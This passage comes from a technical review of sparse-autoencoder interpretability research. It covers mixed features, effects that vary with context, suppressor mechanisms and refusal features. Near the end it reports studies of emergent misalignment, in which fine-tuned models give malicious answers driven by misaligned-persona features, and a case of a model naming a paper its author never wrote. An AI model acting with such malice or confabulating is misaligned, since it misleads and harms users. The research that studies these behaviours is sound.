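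Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only as S approaches 1, when concepts are so rare that hardly any token contains more than one. In that limit, the solution is also unique if there are exactly as many features as concepts. Language-model SAEs typically have tens or hundreds of active features per token, so real text seems far from that limit.

Every decoder direction in the example is correct, so this failure is different from mixing. It also affects ablation less than labelling. The language model's later layers receive the same vector as the SAE, and in that vector the two opposed concepts have already cancelled to 0.2. A small ablation effect can therefore accurately measure what is left for those layers to use.

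Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, ask what it would cost to forbid mixing altogether. They describe an SAE by three numbers: its rate R (the average number of active features), its distortion D (the average squared error), and its polysemanticity, defined as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Bigr)$$

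where $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions and m is the number of features. It is zero when every feature lines up with a single concept.

Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion, because it leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but it doesn't show that either quantity must rise.

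To put a size on the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are at right angles and either present or absent, that the SAE has no offsets, and that each feature is a plain sum of concepts. For a monosemantic SAE, rate and distortion then always add up to the same total:

$$R + D = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

In a monosemantic SAE, each concept present either has its own active feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the error. Mixed features can make the sum of rate and error lower. Suppose concepts A and B occur together on 40% of tokens and A occurs alone on 10%. The average number of concepts present is 0.9, so a monosemantic SAE with no error needs 0.9 active features per token. An SAE with one feature for A alone and another for A and B together could also have no error, with only 0.5 active features per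 token. This is full absorption again, and here it is the efficient code for concepts that often occur together.

This result covers merged concepts but not opposed ones, because it assumes that features are plain sums, which excludes negative components. Mencattini and colleagues don't claim that their formulas hold exactly for real SAEs, but they used the trade-off, which a valid measure of polysemanticity should show, to test existing measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed, and automatic scoring of written explanations did worse than much simpler measures. This is a reason for caution about explanation scores, which much of the evidence on monosemanticity relies on.

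### One axis, two features

Features can also oppose each other without mixing concepts. If a model represents pressure along one direction, with "too high" at one end and "too low" at the other, a single feature can cover only one end because its activation is never negative. The SAE needs a second feature, pointing the opposite way, to cover the other end.

If two features point in opposite directions along one axis, and moving in one of those directions raises the metric, the feature pointing that way promotes the behaviour and the other suppresses it. The model may have no separate mechanism for suppression, only a single quantity that the SAE represents with two features.

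Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, tend to form antipodal pairs. The two features in a pair have nearly opposite decoder directions, and together they reconstruct one direction of the residual stream. This finding is about geometry and covers dense features, not the rarer ones that researchers usually label.

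Opposite directions need not mean that two features counteract each other on any given token. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$$

where the second factor is the average product of their activations. Two opposed features that are never active together have an interaction of zero. A negative value means that they partly cancel in the reconstruction, and Costa and Tolooshams note that this alone doesn't imply harm or benefit to the model's later behaviour.

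One remedy is to let activations be negative. AbsTopK does this by keeping the k activations with the largest absolute values. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) does so by extending the Gated SAE. Each feature is inactive when the input's component along its decoder direction is within a learned band, and takes a positive or negative value when the component is outside that band.

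If a fraction p of concepts come in opposite pairs, a signed SAE needs only $1 - p/2$ times as many features as an unsigned one. It adds three numbers per feature to a decoder direction of 2,048 entries, so by this count it uses fewer parameters overall once p exceeds about 0.3%.

Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE with 16,384 features and an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768, at three places in each of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 features active on average, the signed SAE's share of dead features (those that never become active) was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in all six settings. In three settings, it also reconstructed at least as well at every sparsity level tested. In the other three, the Gated SAE was sometimes slightly better, by at most 0.025 in R², the share of variance explained. At full width, the signed SAE was less reliable. Some runs on SmolLM3-3B's residual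 stream reconstructed far worse than a constant would have, although different threshold settings prevented this.

The gains in interpretability are smaller. In a blinded audit, raters seldom found an opposition they could name between the two sides of a signed feature, and the same was true of the baselines. A signed feature can also represent two unrelated concepts that share a direction. This reduces the number of features needed but makes the feature polysemantic, so the reduction is not evidence that meaningful opposites are common. Intervention results were more favourable. One signed feature could be used to push the output either way, while a pair of seemingly opposite ordinary features could not. The pair's failure also weakens the case for treating every antipodal pair in an ordinary SAE as two halves of one axis.

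Mixed signs also remain when features can have negative activations. When such a feature's activation changes from positive to negative, its contribution changes sign too, even if the gradient stays the same. A promoter and a suppressor that would have been two separate features become one feature with mixed signs.

### How mixing can produce an apparent suppressor

Suppose that training has produced a feature with decoder direction $P - 0.6Q$, where P and Q are at right angles. The texts that activate it are all about P, so a researcher labels it "P". Let its activation be 1, and suppose that the later layers weight P by 1 and Q by 2, meaning that one unit of each raises the metric by that much. The feature's contribution is then

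$$1 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 2 = -0.2$$

Ablating the feature strengthens the behaviour, so "P" looks like a suppressor. If the later layers weight Q by 0.5 instead, the contribution is $1 - 0.3 = +0.7$, and the feature is a promoter. It becomes a suppressor when the weight on Q exceeds about 1.67. The weights can differ between prompts, so the feature could be sign-mixed. Researchers can test this by ablating it in different contexts.

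Neither concept suppresses anything in this example, since both P and Q raise the metric throughout. The negative contribution comes from what ablation does to the activation vector:

$$x' = x - (P - 0.6Q) = x - P + 0.6Q$$

Removing the feature takes away P and adds some Q. If the text has nothing to do with Q, the behaviour becomes stronger because the experimenter has added Q.

A component of −0.6 is large. In the simplified calculation for hedging, it would require Q to be present on, say, 5% of tokens with P and 65% of tokens without it, or to be much stronger than P when present. With a component of −0.1, the later layers would have to weight Q more than ten times as heavily as P. But a low L0 can give one feature negative components of many concepts, and their effects add up.

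Simulations show that training can produce negative components, and measurements in language models are consistent with this but don't isolate the negative components. If the gradient approximation holds, the sign of a mixed direction's contribution follows by arithmetic, and Guo and colleagues found that the gradient usually predicts the sign correctly. The claim that mixing accounts for suppressors found in real language models is still an inference. One could test it with the method Chanin and colleagues used on "short", by estimating the direction of Q independently, removing it from the feature's decoder direction, and ablating what remains. If the contribution turns positive, the feature was a suppressor only because of its Q component.

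## Does a feature push the output the same way in every context?

A feature's decoder direction is fixed, but its effect also depends on how the later layers respond, which can vary with the rest of the prompt.

Suppose a later layer contains two neurons that both read the feature with a weight of 1 and output zero whenever their input is negative. The first neuron raises the logit of "are" and the second lowers it by the same amount. On one prompt, the rest of the residual stream gives the first neuron an input of 2 and the second an input of −5. A feature activation of 1 raises these to 3 and −4, so the first neuron's output rises by 1, the second's stays at zero, and the feature promotes "are". On another prompt the two inputs are swapped, and the same feature suppresses "are". This can happen even if the decoder direction doesn't mix concepts, although a mixed direction gives the later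 layers more to respond to.

Attention makes the effect depend on other tokens as well. An attention head computes a query from the current token, compares it with keys from earlier tokens, and copies information from those that match. Removing a feature can change the query, and what the head then copies depends on which words the prompt contains. Transformers also normalise the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its size, before each layer reads it and again before the unembedding. The same vector is therefore scaled down more when the rest of the stream is large, and removing it can change the scale of everything else.

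The residual stream also carries the feature's vector directly to the unembedding, where it promotes the same tokens each time. This direct effect is steadier than the feature's effects through later layers, but whether it outweighs them has to be measured.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how consistently a feature pushes the output across contexts. They removed one feature at a time from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12, about halfway through its 26 layers. For each feature, they did this in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the logit of every token in the vocabulary changed. This gave each feature a set of vectors, one per context. They used a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, each with about 65,000 features.

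FEGA first scales each vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the scaled vectors for one feature, the test for a single shared direction is their mean pairwise similarity:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

C is 1 if the feature changes the logits in exactly the same direction every time. FEGA calls the cloud a directed ray if C is at least 0.8.

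A low C can have several causes. One is that the effects all lie on one line but point in opposite directions along it, so that they cancel in the average. To detect this, FEGA finds the line that best fits the cloud and counts how many effects point each way along it, $n_+$ and $n_-$. The axis-split fraction is the smaller count as a share of the total:

$$B = \frac{\min(n_+, n_-)}{n}$$

A cloud that fails the first test is antipodal if a single line accounts for at least 80% of its directional variation and B is at least 0.15.

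These thresholds leave some reversals out of the antipodal class. Take a feature with 64 effects that lie exactly on one line. If 3 are reversed, C is still 0.82 and the feature counts as a directed ray. With 4 to 9 reversed, it passes neither test, and it counts as antipodal only when at least 10 are reversed. FEGA has a fallback class, one-dimensional diffuse, for clouds that come close to a line but fail both tests.

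If neither test succeeds, FEGA checks for several distinct directions, then for a subspace of at most 8 dimensions that contains nearly all the variation, and then for an average direction with low-dimensional variation around it. It assigns the first class that fits. The logit changes are calculated as ablated minus baseline, so they have the opposite sign to the feature's contribution. This doesn't affect the classes, because reversing every vector leaves the similarities between them unchanged.

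### How often do effects share a direction, or reverse?

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to two groups of features. Value-like features are tied to stable facts. To find them, the researchers used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and an automatic search for features that could replace the model's answer with another city's country. Pointer-like features are tied to operations on whatever the prompt contains. The researchers selected them from four tasks:

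- **Copying:** find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and output the word that followed it.
- **Word labels:** output the label that the prompt has assigned to a set of trigger words.
- **Rule completion:** complete rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- **Translation:** translate single words, which also requires stored knowledge and so makes this a hybrid task.

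A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently so across different prompt formats.

The search selected 19,382 value-like features across the three SAEs, but 8,750 of them had too few measurable effects to classify. The table totals the results for the rest and for the 239 pointer-like selections. Among the pointer-like selections, a feature counts once for each task it was selected for.

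| Class | Value-like features (10,632) | Pointer-like features (239) |
|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Antipodal | 14 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Several distinct directions | 12 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Low-dimensional subspace | 1,417 (13.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Low-dimensional variation around an average | 607 (5.7%) | 0 |
| One-dimensional diffuse | 8 (0.1%) | 0 |
| High-dimensional or diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
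| No class fits | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

Very few features push the logits in one consistent direction. Even fewer are antipodal, meaning they push in one direction in some contexts and in the opposite direction in others. This is the simplest way for a feature to have mixed signs, but only 14 features do it, or about one in 760 value-like features. Of these, 12 are in the ReLU SAE, 2 are in the Matryoshka SAE and none are in the TopK SAE.

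Value-like features have more orderly effects than pointer-like ones, but those effects usually span several dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might favour rival countries on one prompt, shift associations with languages on another, and alter the grammar on a third. The share of classified value-like features with some low-dimensional structure also varied with the type of SAE, from 14.0% for ReLU to 30.3% for Matryoshka and 36.3% for TopK.

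The largest class, "no class fits", is the hardest to interpret. Its clouds met none of the criteria, including those for being diffuse, so the label isn't evidence that a feature's effects were unrelated. A feature with a mean similarity of 0.7 would fail the test for one direction even though its effects mostly agree. Reversals can also occur inside the other classes, since a two-dimensional subspace has room for opposite directions. The antipodal count therefore covers only clean reversals, and the number of features that sometimes reverse could be much higher. The results also come from a single layer of one small model, and features nearer the output may be more consistent because fewer layers remain to change their effects.

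### Reversing the logits and reversing the metric

The antipodal share doesn't estimate the share of sign-mixed features either, because a contribution has a sign only on a chosen metric. FEGA compares changes across the whole vocabulary, while a typical metric uses two tokens. An invented feature shows how the two can differ. The table lists what the feature adds to three logits in two contexts, and it leaves the other logits unchanged:

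| Context | "was" | "are" | "is" | Contribution to "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2.0 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Second | +2.0 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The similarity between these two effects is 0.98, so a feature that alternated between them would easily count as a directed ray. It would also be sign-mixed on this metric, because the metric ignores the one token the feature strongly affects.

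A feature's effects on the logits can reverse between contexts while its contribution to the metric keeps the same sign, if the metric changes with the prompt. For example, a feature might raise the "France" logit by 1 and lower the "Japan" logit by 1 when the answer is France, and do the opposite when the answer is Japan. If the metric is the correct country's logit minus the other's, the feature contributes +2 in both contexts, so it is a promoter in both. An exact reversal of the logit effects guarantees a change of sign only if the metric is the same weighted sum of logits in every context and the effects don't cancel out in that sum.

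Context matters most for pointer-like features. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Such a feature could support the correct answer every time and still have effects that look diffuse.

### Diffuse effects and real causal roles

Joint ablations show that the pointer-like features do matter for their tasks. Hoang and colleagues removed all the features selected for a task at once, at the last token of the prompt, this time keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. For comparison, they ran 20 matched random controls, each removing the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength. They used only examples that the intact model answers correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. Each cell gives the accuracy after removing the selected features, then the average after removing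 the controls, with the number of features in brackets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 (5) | 65.1 / 95.7 (5) | 64.3 / 95.8 (4) |
| Word labels | 76.5 / 93.4 (25) | 18.4 / 93.6 (9) | 19.9 / 94.7 (14) |
| Rule completion | 71.3 / 94.4 (78) | 47.1 / 95.7 (22) | 17.9 / 92.1 (20) |
| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 (27) | 72.9 / 98.2 (14) | 66.0 / 97.5 (16) |

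The selected features did more damage than the controls in all 12 combinations. The difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE but large elsewhere. Removing 9 features from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on word labels from 100% to 18.4%. FEGA found no directed ray for any of those 9. Five fitted no class, three were diffuse, and one had effects in a low-dimensional subspace. A feature set can therefore be important for a behaviour even when its members have no stable direction in the logits.

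The experiment can't show whether every feature in a set helps. Accuracy starts at 100%, so ablating a suppressor can't raise it, and ablating the whole set at once shows only the net effect. The large drops could come from sets that contain only promoters or from sets in which promoters outweigh suppressors.

### Input features, output features and clear labels

Effects that vary this much are hard to predict from a label based on what activates a feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025), which Hoang and colleagues summarise, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. Steering means adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. How well this works depends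 on the type of feature chosen, and choosing by activation patterns alone can miss the features that have the desired effect.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested on a larger scale whether SAEs with clearly labelled features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored an SAE's interpretability by how accurately a language model, given a feature's description, predicted which texts activate the feature. To score steering, they added a feature's direction while the model followed an instruction. A language model then rated the response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: how well it expressed the feature's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a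 response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they agree on every pair of items, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the rankings of the 90 SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features (τ = 0.54). Among SAEs with about 520 or 820 active features, the estimates were slightly negative but not significantly different from zero.

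Choosing features by what they do to the output improved steering considerably. In the preprint of the same study, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, report the results of choosing features with a score from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that measures effects on the output:

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
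| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The last row uses Wang and colleagues' measure of how much amplifying a feature sharpens or flattens the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They ranked features by the size of this change, tested several groups from the ranking and kept the group that steered best, which may overstate how well the method works. All the scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. In the 2026 version, they report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears (τ ≈ 0) once they select features this way.

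This is only indirect evidence about the signs of contributions. The rankings compare whole SAEs, so they don't measure how often a clearly labelled feature has an unexpected effect. Steering also adds a direction, often where the feature would have been inactive, whereas ablation removes it only where it is active. The scores don't show whether an effect keeps its sign as the steering strength changes, because the researchers tried six strengths and kept the best. Still, the results show that a high interpretability score is a poor predictor of what a feature can do to the output.

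### Single-token features

A feature's effect is most likely to keep the same sign across contexts when the feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. The clearest case is single-token features, which activate on one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "triangle", "Triangle" and "triangles", and whose decoder directions tend to favour that same item. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) multiplied decoder directions by the unembedding matrix and found that the token a feature's direction favoured most was also the token that activated it most for 89% of single-token features, compared with 12% of polysemantic ones.

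For their ablations, they selected features whose decoder direction is much closer to one token's embedding than to any other token's. They zero-ablated each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 text sequences and averaged the change in its token's logit. They also ablated control features with similar activation strength. The main tests covered every available layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in total. In 178 of those layers, ablating the selected features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did. Of the 30 layers without a significant difference, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in these tests.

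A single-token feature usually raises the logit of its own token, but not always. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the feature lowered its token's logit on average for 88.3% of the 2,872 features. For the other 11.7%, the average change was zero or positive.

Many of the effects are also tiny, which makes their signs less informative. The median change was −0.0024 for Google's GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and −0.37 for the LlamaScope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. In the Gemma models, average effects were much larger in late layers than in early ones, as one would expect if the direct path stays more intact when fewer layers remain. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the largest average effect, −1.83, was at layer 1.

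Part of the effect comes from the geometry of the decoder directions alone. Cho and colleagues also compared single-token features with the other features whose decoder directions were closest to the same token's embedding. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing those other features lowered the token's logit by 1.32 on average, while removing the single-token features lowered it by 1.91. The single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested.

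The size of a feature's contribution depends heavily on the SAE, even for the same language model and token. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with the GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE. In TopK SAEs for layer 1, the average drop shrank from 0.152 with 25 active features to 0.036 with 100. A ranking of features by contribution therefore partly reflects how the SAE was trained. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating ablations when switching to a different SAE family.

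Two design choices limit what can be concluded about context from these results. The first is averaging over positions, which can hide reversals, as it would for the invented France feature. The second is the choice of logit. A single-token feature is active mainly where the model has just read its token, but the logits at that position are for the next token. The experiment therefore largely measures how much a "triangle" feature supports a second "triangle". If the metric were the log-probability of the actual next token, the same feature's effect could change sign, as the Arabic-script feature's does.

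## How can a feature hold a behaviour back, and where has this been observed?

Several mechanisms can give a feature a negative contribution, and we often can't distinguish them with a single ablation. We can compare them using feature B from the first section's example. Removing it raised the metric, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", from 2.0 to 2.8. Suppose the two logits were 5.0 and 3.0 before the ablation.

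### Four routes to a negative contribution

Feature B might lower the logit of "are" directly. Let $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ be the vectors that the unembedding matrix uses to compute the two logits. Ignoring normalisation, the part of the contribution that bypasses the later layers is

$$f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot u_{\text{are}} - d_i \cdot u_{\text{is}}\bigr)$$

and on this route the first product is negative. Ablation raises "are" from 5.0 to 5.8 and leaves "is" at 3.0. The rise remains even if the experimenter freezes the outputs of all later layers at their original values.

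The feature might instead support a competing answer. The second product is then positive, and ablation lowers "is" from 3.0 to 2.2 without changing "are". The metric rises by the same 0.8. Probabilities can't distinguish the two cases, because when one token's logit falls, the probability of every other token rises. The suppressor that Guo and colleagues reported, whose removal made "Turkish" more probable, could therefore work in either way. To tell which, we would have to compare each logit with a reference such as the average over the vocabulary, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

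On a longer route, the feature inhibits a later feature that promotes the behaviour. Suppose the later feature's activation is

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - w f_i)$$

where $a$ is the rest of its input and $w$ is positive. Ablating feature i lets $g$ rise, and the metric rises with it. An experimenter can check this by measuring $g$ before and after, and then by repeating the ablation with $g$ held at its original value. If the metric no longer rises, the inhibition of that later feature explains the effect. Evidence of this kind identifies a target, whereas a higher metric alone does not.

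Finally, the feature might gate another pathway. Let $p$ be what the pathway would add to the metric at full strength, and $s(f_i)$ the fraction that gets through. The contribution is then

$$C_i = \bigl(s(f_i) - s(0)\bigr)\,p$$

If the feature closes the gate, the bracket is negative. The feature then suppresses the behaviour when the pathway supports it, promotes the behaviour when the pathway opposes it, and has no effect when the pathway carries no signal. Testing for a gate therefore requires removing the pathway as well as the feature. Gating overlaps with inhibition, because a feature that pushes $g$ to zero also closes the pathway that runs through $g$.

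### Attention heads that lower the right answer

Researchers already knew of attention heads with negative contributions before they began ablating SAE features. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small picks the next name in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the logit of the correct name, "Mary", minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56. They then replaced each head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that avoid other attention heads.

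The metric fell sharply for three heads, called "name movers", which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. It rose sharply for two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head), called "negative name movers", which also attend to names but write the opposite of what a name mover would write. To check this, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended to a single name, then reversed the sign. That name was among the five highest logits 98% of the time for the negative name movers, compared with 12% for an average head. Together, the substitution and this check of the weights are good evidence of direct suppression.

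The same circuit contains an early example of gating. Four "S-inhibition" heads change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John", the name that occurs twice. Disrupting that signal lowers the metric, so the S-inhibition heads promote the right answer by inhibiting attention to "John". If the metric were the logit of "John", they would presumably be suppressors.

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when it is confidently wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text to find a more general explanation. They describe a mechanism in which earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head then attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit,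 which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. When the head attends to a token, that same token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. When the model is predicting a token, the head's attention matches that token more strongly than any other for 95.7% of the vocabulary. To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except suppress tokens that the model is already predicting. They then measured how far the model's output distribution moved from the original, and compared this with mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

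$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Most of the head's effect on the loss came from its direct effect on the logits, so this is another example of direct suppression, this time over a whole text distribution.

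Head 10.7 lowers the model's overall loss, even though it works against the right answer in the Mary and John task. It suppresses the correct name in that task because earlier heads copy the name from the text. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", the copied token is wrong, so suppressing it helps. A researcher who saw only the Mary and John task might conclude that the head's function is to produce errors.

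This kind of suppressor makes a large contribution only while something else is promoting the behaviour. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, later heads made up for part of the loss. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, almost entirely because they no longer had a copied name to suppress.

### Features that inhibit a refusal

The best evidence that a feature suppresses an identified target comes from questions about people. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport is played by "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model. It apologised that it could find no record of him. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it guessed pickleball. Asked in the chat format about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

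Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder for this instead of an SAE. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, describes how they built a replacement model in which the transcoder stands in for the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. A transcoder also has sparse features, but it learns to reproduce what these layers compute, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce an activation vector. They could therefore estimate the connections between the transcoder's features, which they drew as a graph for each prompt.

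In the Batkin graph, features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Unfamiliar-name features activate the same group. Other features promote naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them by promoting an apology instead. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are weaker or inactive. The Jordan graph contains negative connections to them from "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are candidate suppressors if the behaviour is declining to answer.

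Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening in Claude. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". A third experiment also measured the target features, "unknown name" and "can't answer". When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named one he didn't write, and several known-answer features were weakly active. Strongly inhibiting these raised the activations of the target features and eventually produced a refusal.

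This is inhibition of a named target, and the output changed as predicted in both directions. But the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make Claude decline. The measured change in the target is also weaker as independent evidence than it looks, because their method clamps features up to a chosen layer, and any effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. They chose their examples from the prompts they could explain satisfactorily, which were about a quarter of those they tried.

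Earlier work with SAEs points to a second mechanism. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every SAE feature, they then compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

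$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Each $f$ is the fraction of names on which the feature is active, and reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown entities. They kept the features whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so a feature that scored high only for athletes would not qualify.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity, while adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly. They compared both with steering along ten random features. In a test closer to ablation, they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell considerably. The unknown-entity direction therefore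 suppresses answering. However, the edit is broader than ablating a feature, because it removes the direction at every layer and token, including where the SAE feature would be inactive. The effects were weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the effect may come from gating, in which the features control how much the model recalls about an entity. Certain attention heads in the later layers extract facts about an entity and carry them to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a name reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. A random direction served as the control. These results are consistent with gating, but the experiments measured attention and refusals separately, so they don't establish that the drop in attention causes the refusals. The steering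 was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

The two studies could describe parts of one system, in which recognising a name both enables recall and inhibits the default refusal. This remains a guess, because they used different models and different kinds of features.

### Assistant features and emergent misalignment

In the work on entities, researchers both strengthened and weakened a feature and saw the expected result each time. The evidence that some features hold back misalignment comes almost entirely from strengthening them. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic also gives malicious answers on unrelated ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines it with an SAE of 2 million features, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.

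OpenAI ranked the features by how much their activation changed when the model was fine-tuned on bad advice, and studied the 1,000 whose activation fell most. It added each feature's direction back to the misaligned models separately, at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of the residual stream vector. Several features reduced misalignment, and the one whose activation had fallen most had the strongest effect. Adding it back brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas the other effective features made answers less coherent.

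That feature is active on explanatory and instructional web text, and in chats it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Seven of the ten most effective features are about explanations, advice or answers to questions. The other three are about sad news, quotes in official announcements and formal documents, which fit the idea of a helpful assistant less well.

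Testing whether these features normally hold misalignment back requires removing them. OpenAI ran a similar test by subtracting their directions from the original model, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when subtracted. By contrast, features for misaligned personas could steer the model towards or away from misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it.

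The evidence that the assistant features are suppressors is therefore weak, although the asymmetry has a plausible explanation. Head 10.7 has little to suppress when no other head is copying a name, and an assistant feature may likewise have little to suppress in a model with no active misaligned persona. Ablating the assistant feature in a mildly misaligned model, where both kinds of feature are still active, would test this. The steering results are also ambiguous, because the added direction might either inhibit the misaligned-persona features or support an ordinary helpful answer that competes with the malicious one. Measuring the persona features' activations during steering would help distinguish the two.

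### The reported veto on cultural knowledge

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* starts from a removal experiment, but its metric measures the behaviour only indirectly. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They grouped the questions as benign, moderate or sensitive, with the last group covering topics such as domestic violence and religious tolerance. When a model declined a sensitive question, they read its logits for the possible answers. These matched the surveys slightly better than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an "alignment veto", meaning that safety training blocks an answer the model has already formed.

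To look for the mechanism, they trained 30 TopK SAEs on layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B, an open model, each with 8,192 features and a different random starting point. In each SAE, they picked the feature whose activity best identified sensitive questions. In their main example, this feature was active on 28.6% of sensitive items, under 0.4% of moderate ones and no benign ones. Zero-ablating the chosen feature raised the model's predicted answer on sensitive questions by an average of 0.292 points across the 30 SAEs (p < 0.001). The average was 0.294 for a version of the model from an earlier stage of training.

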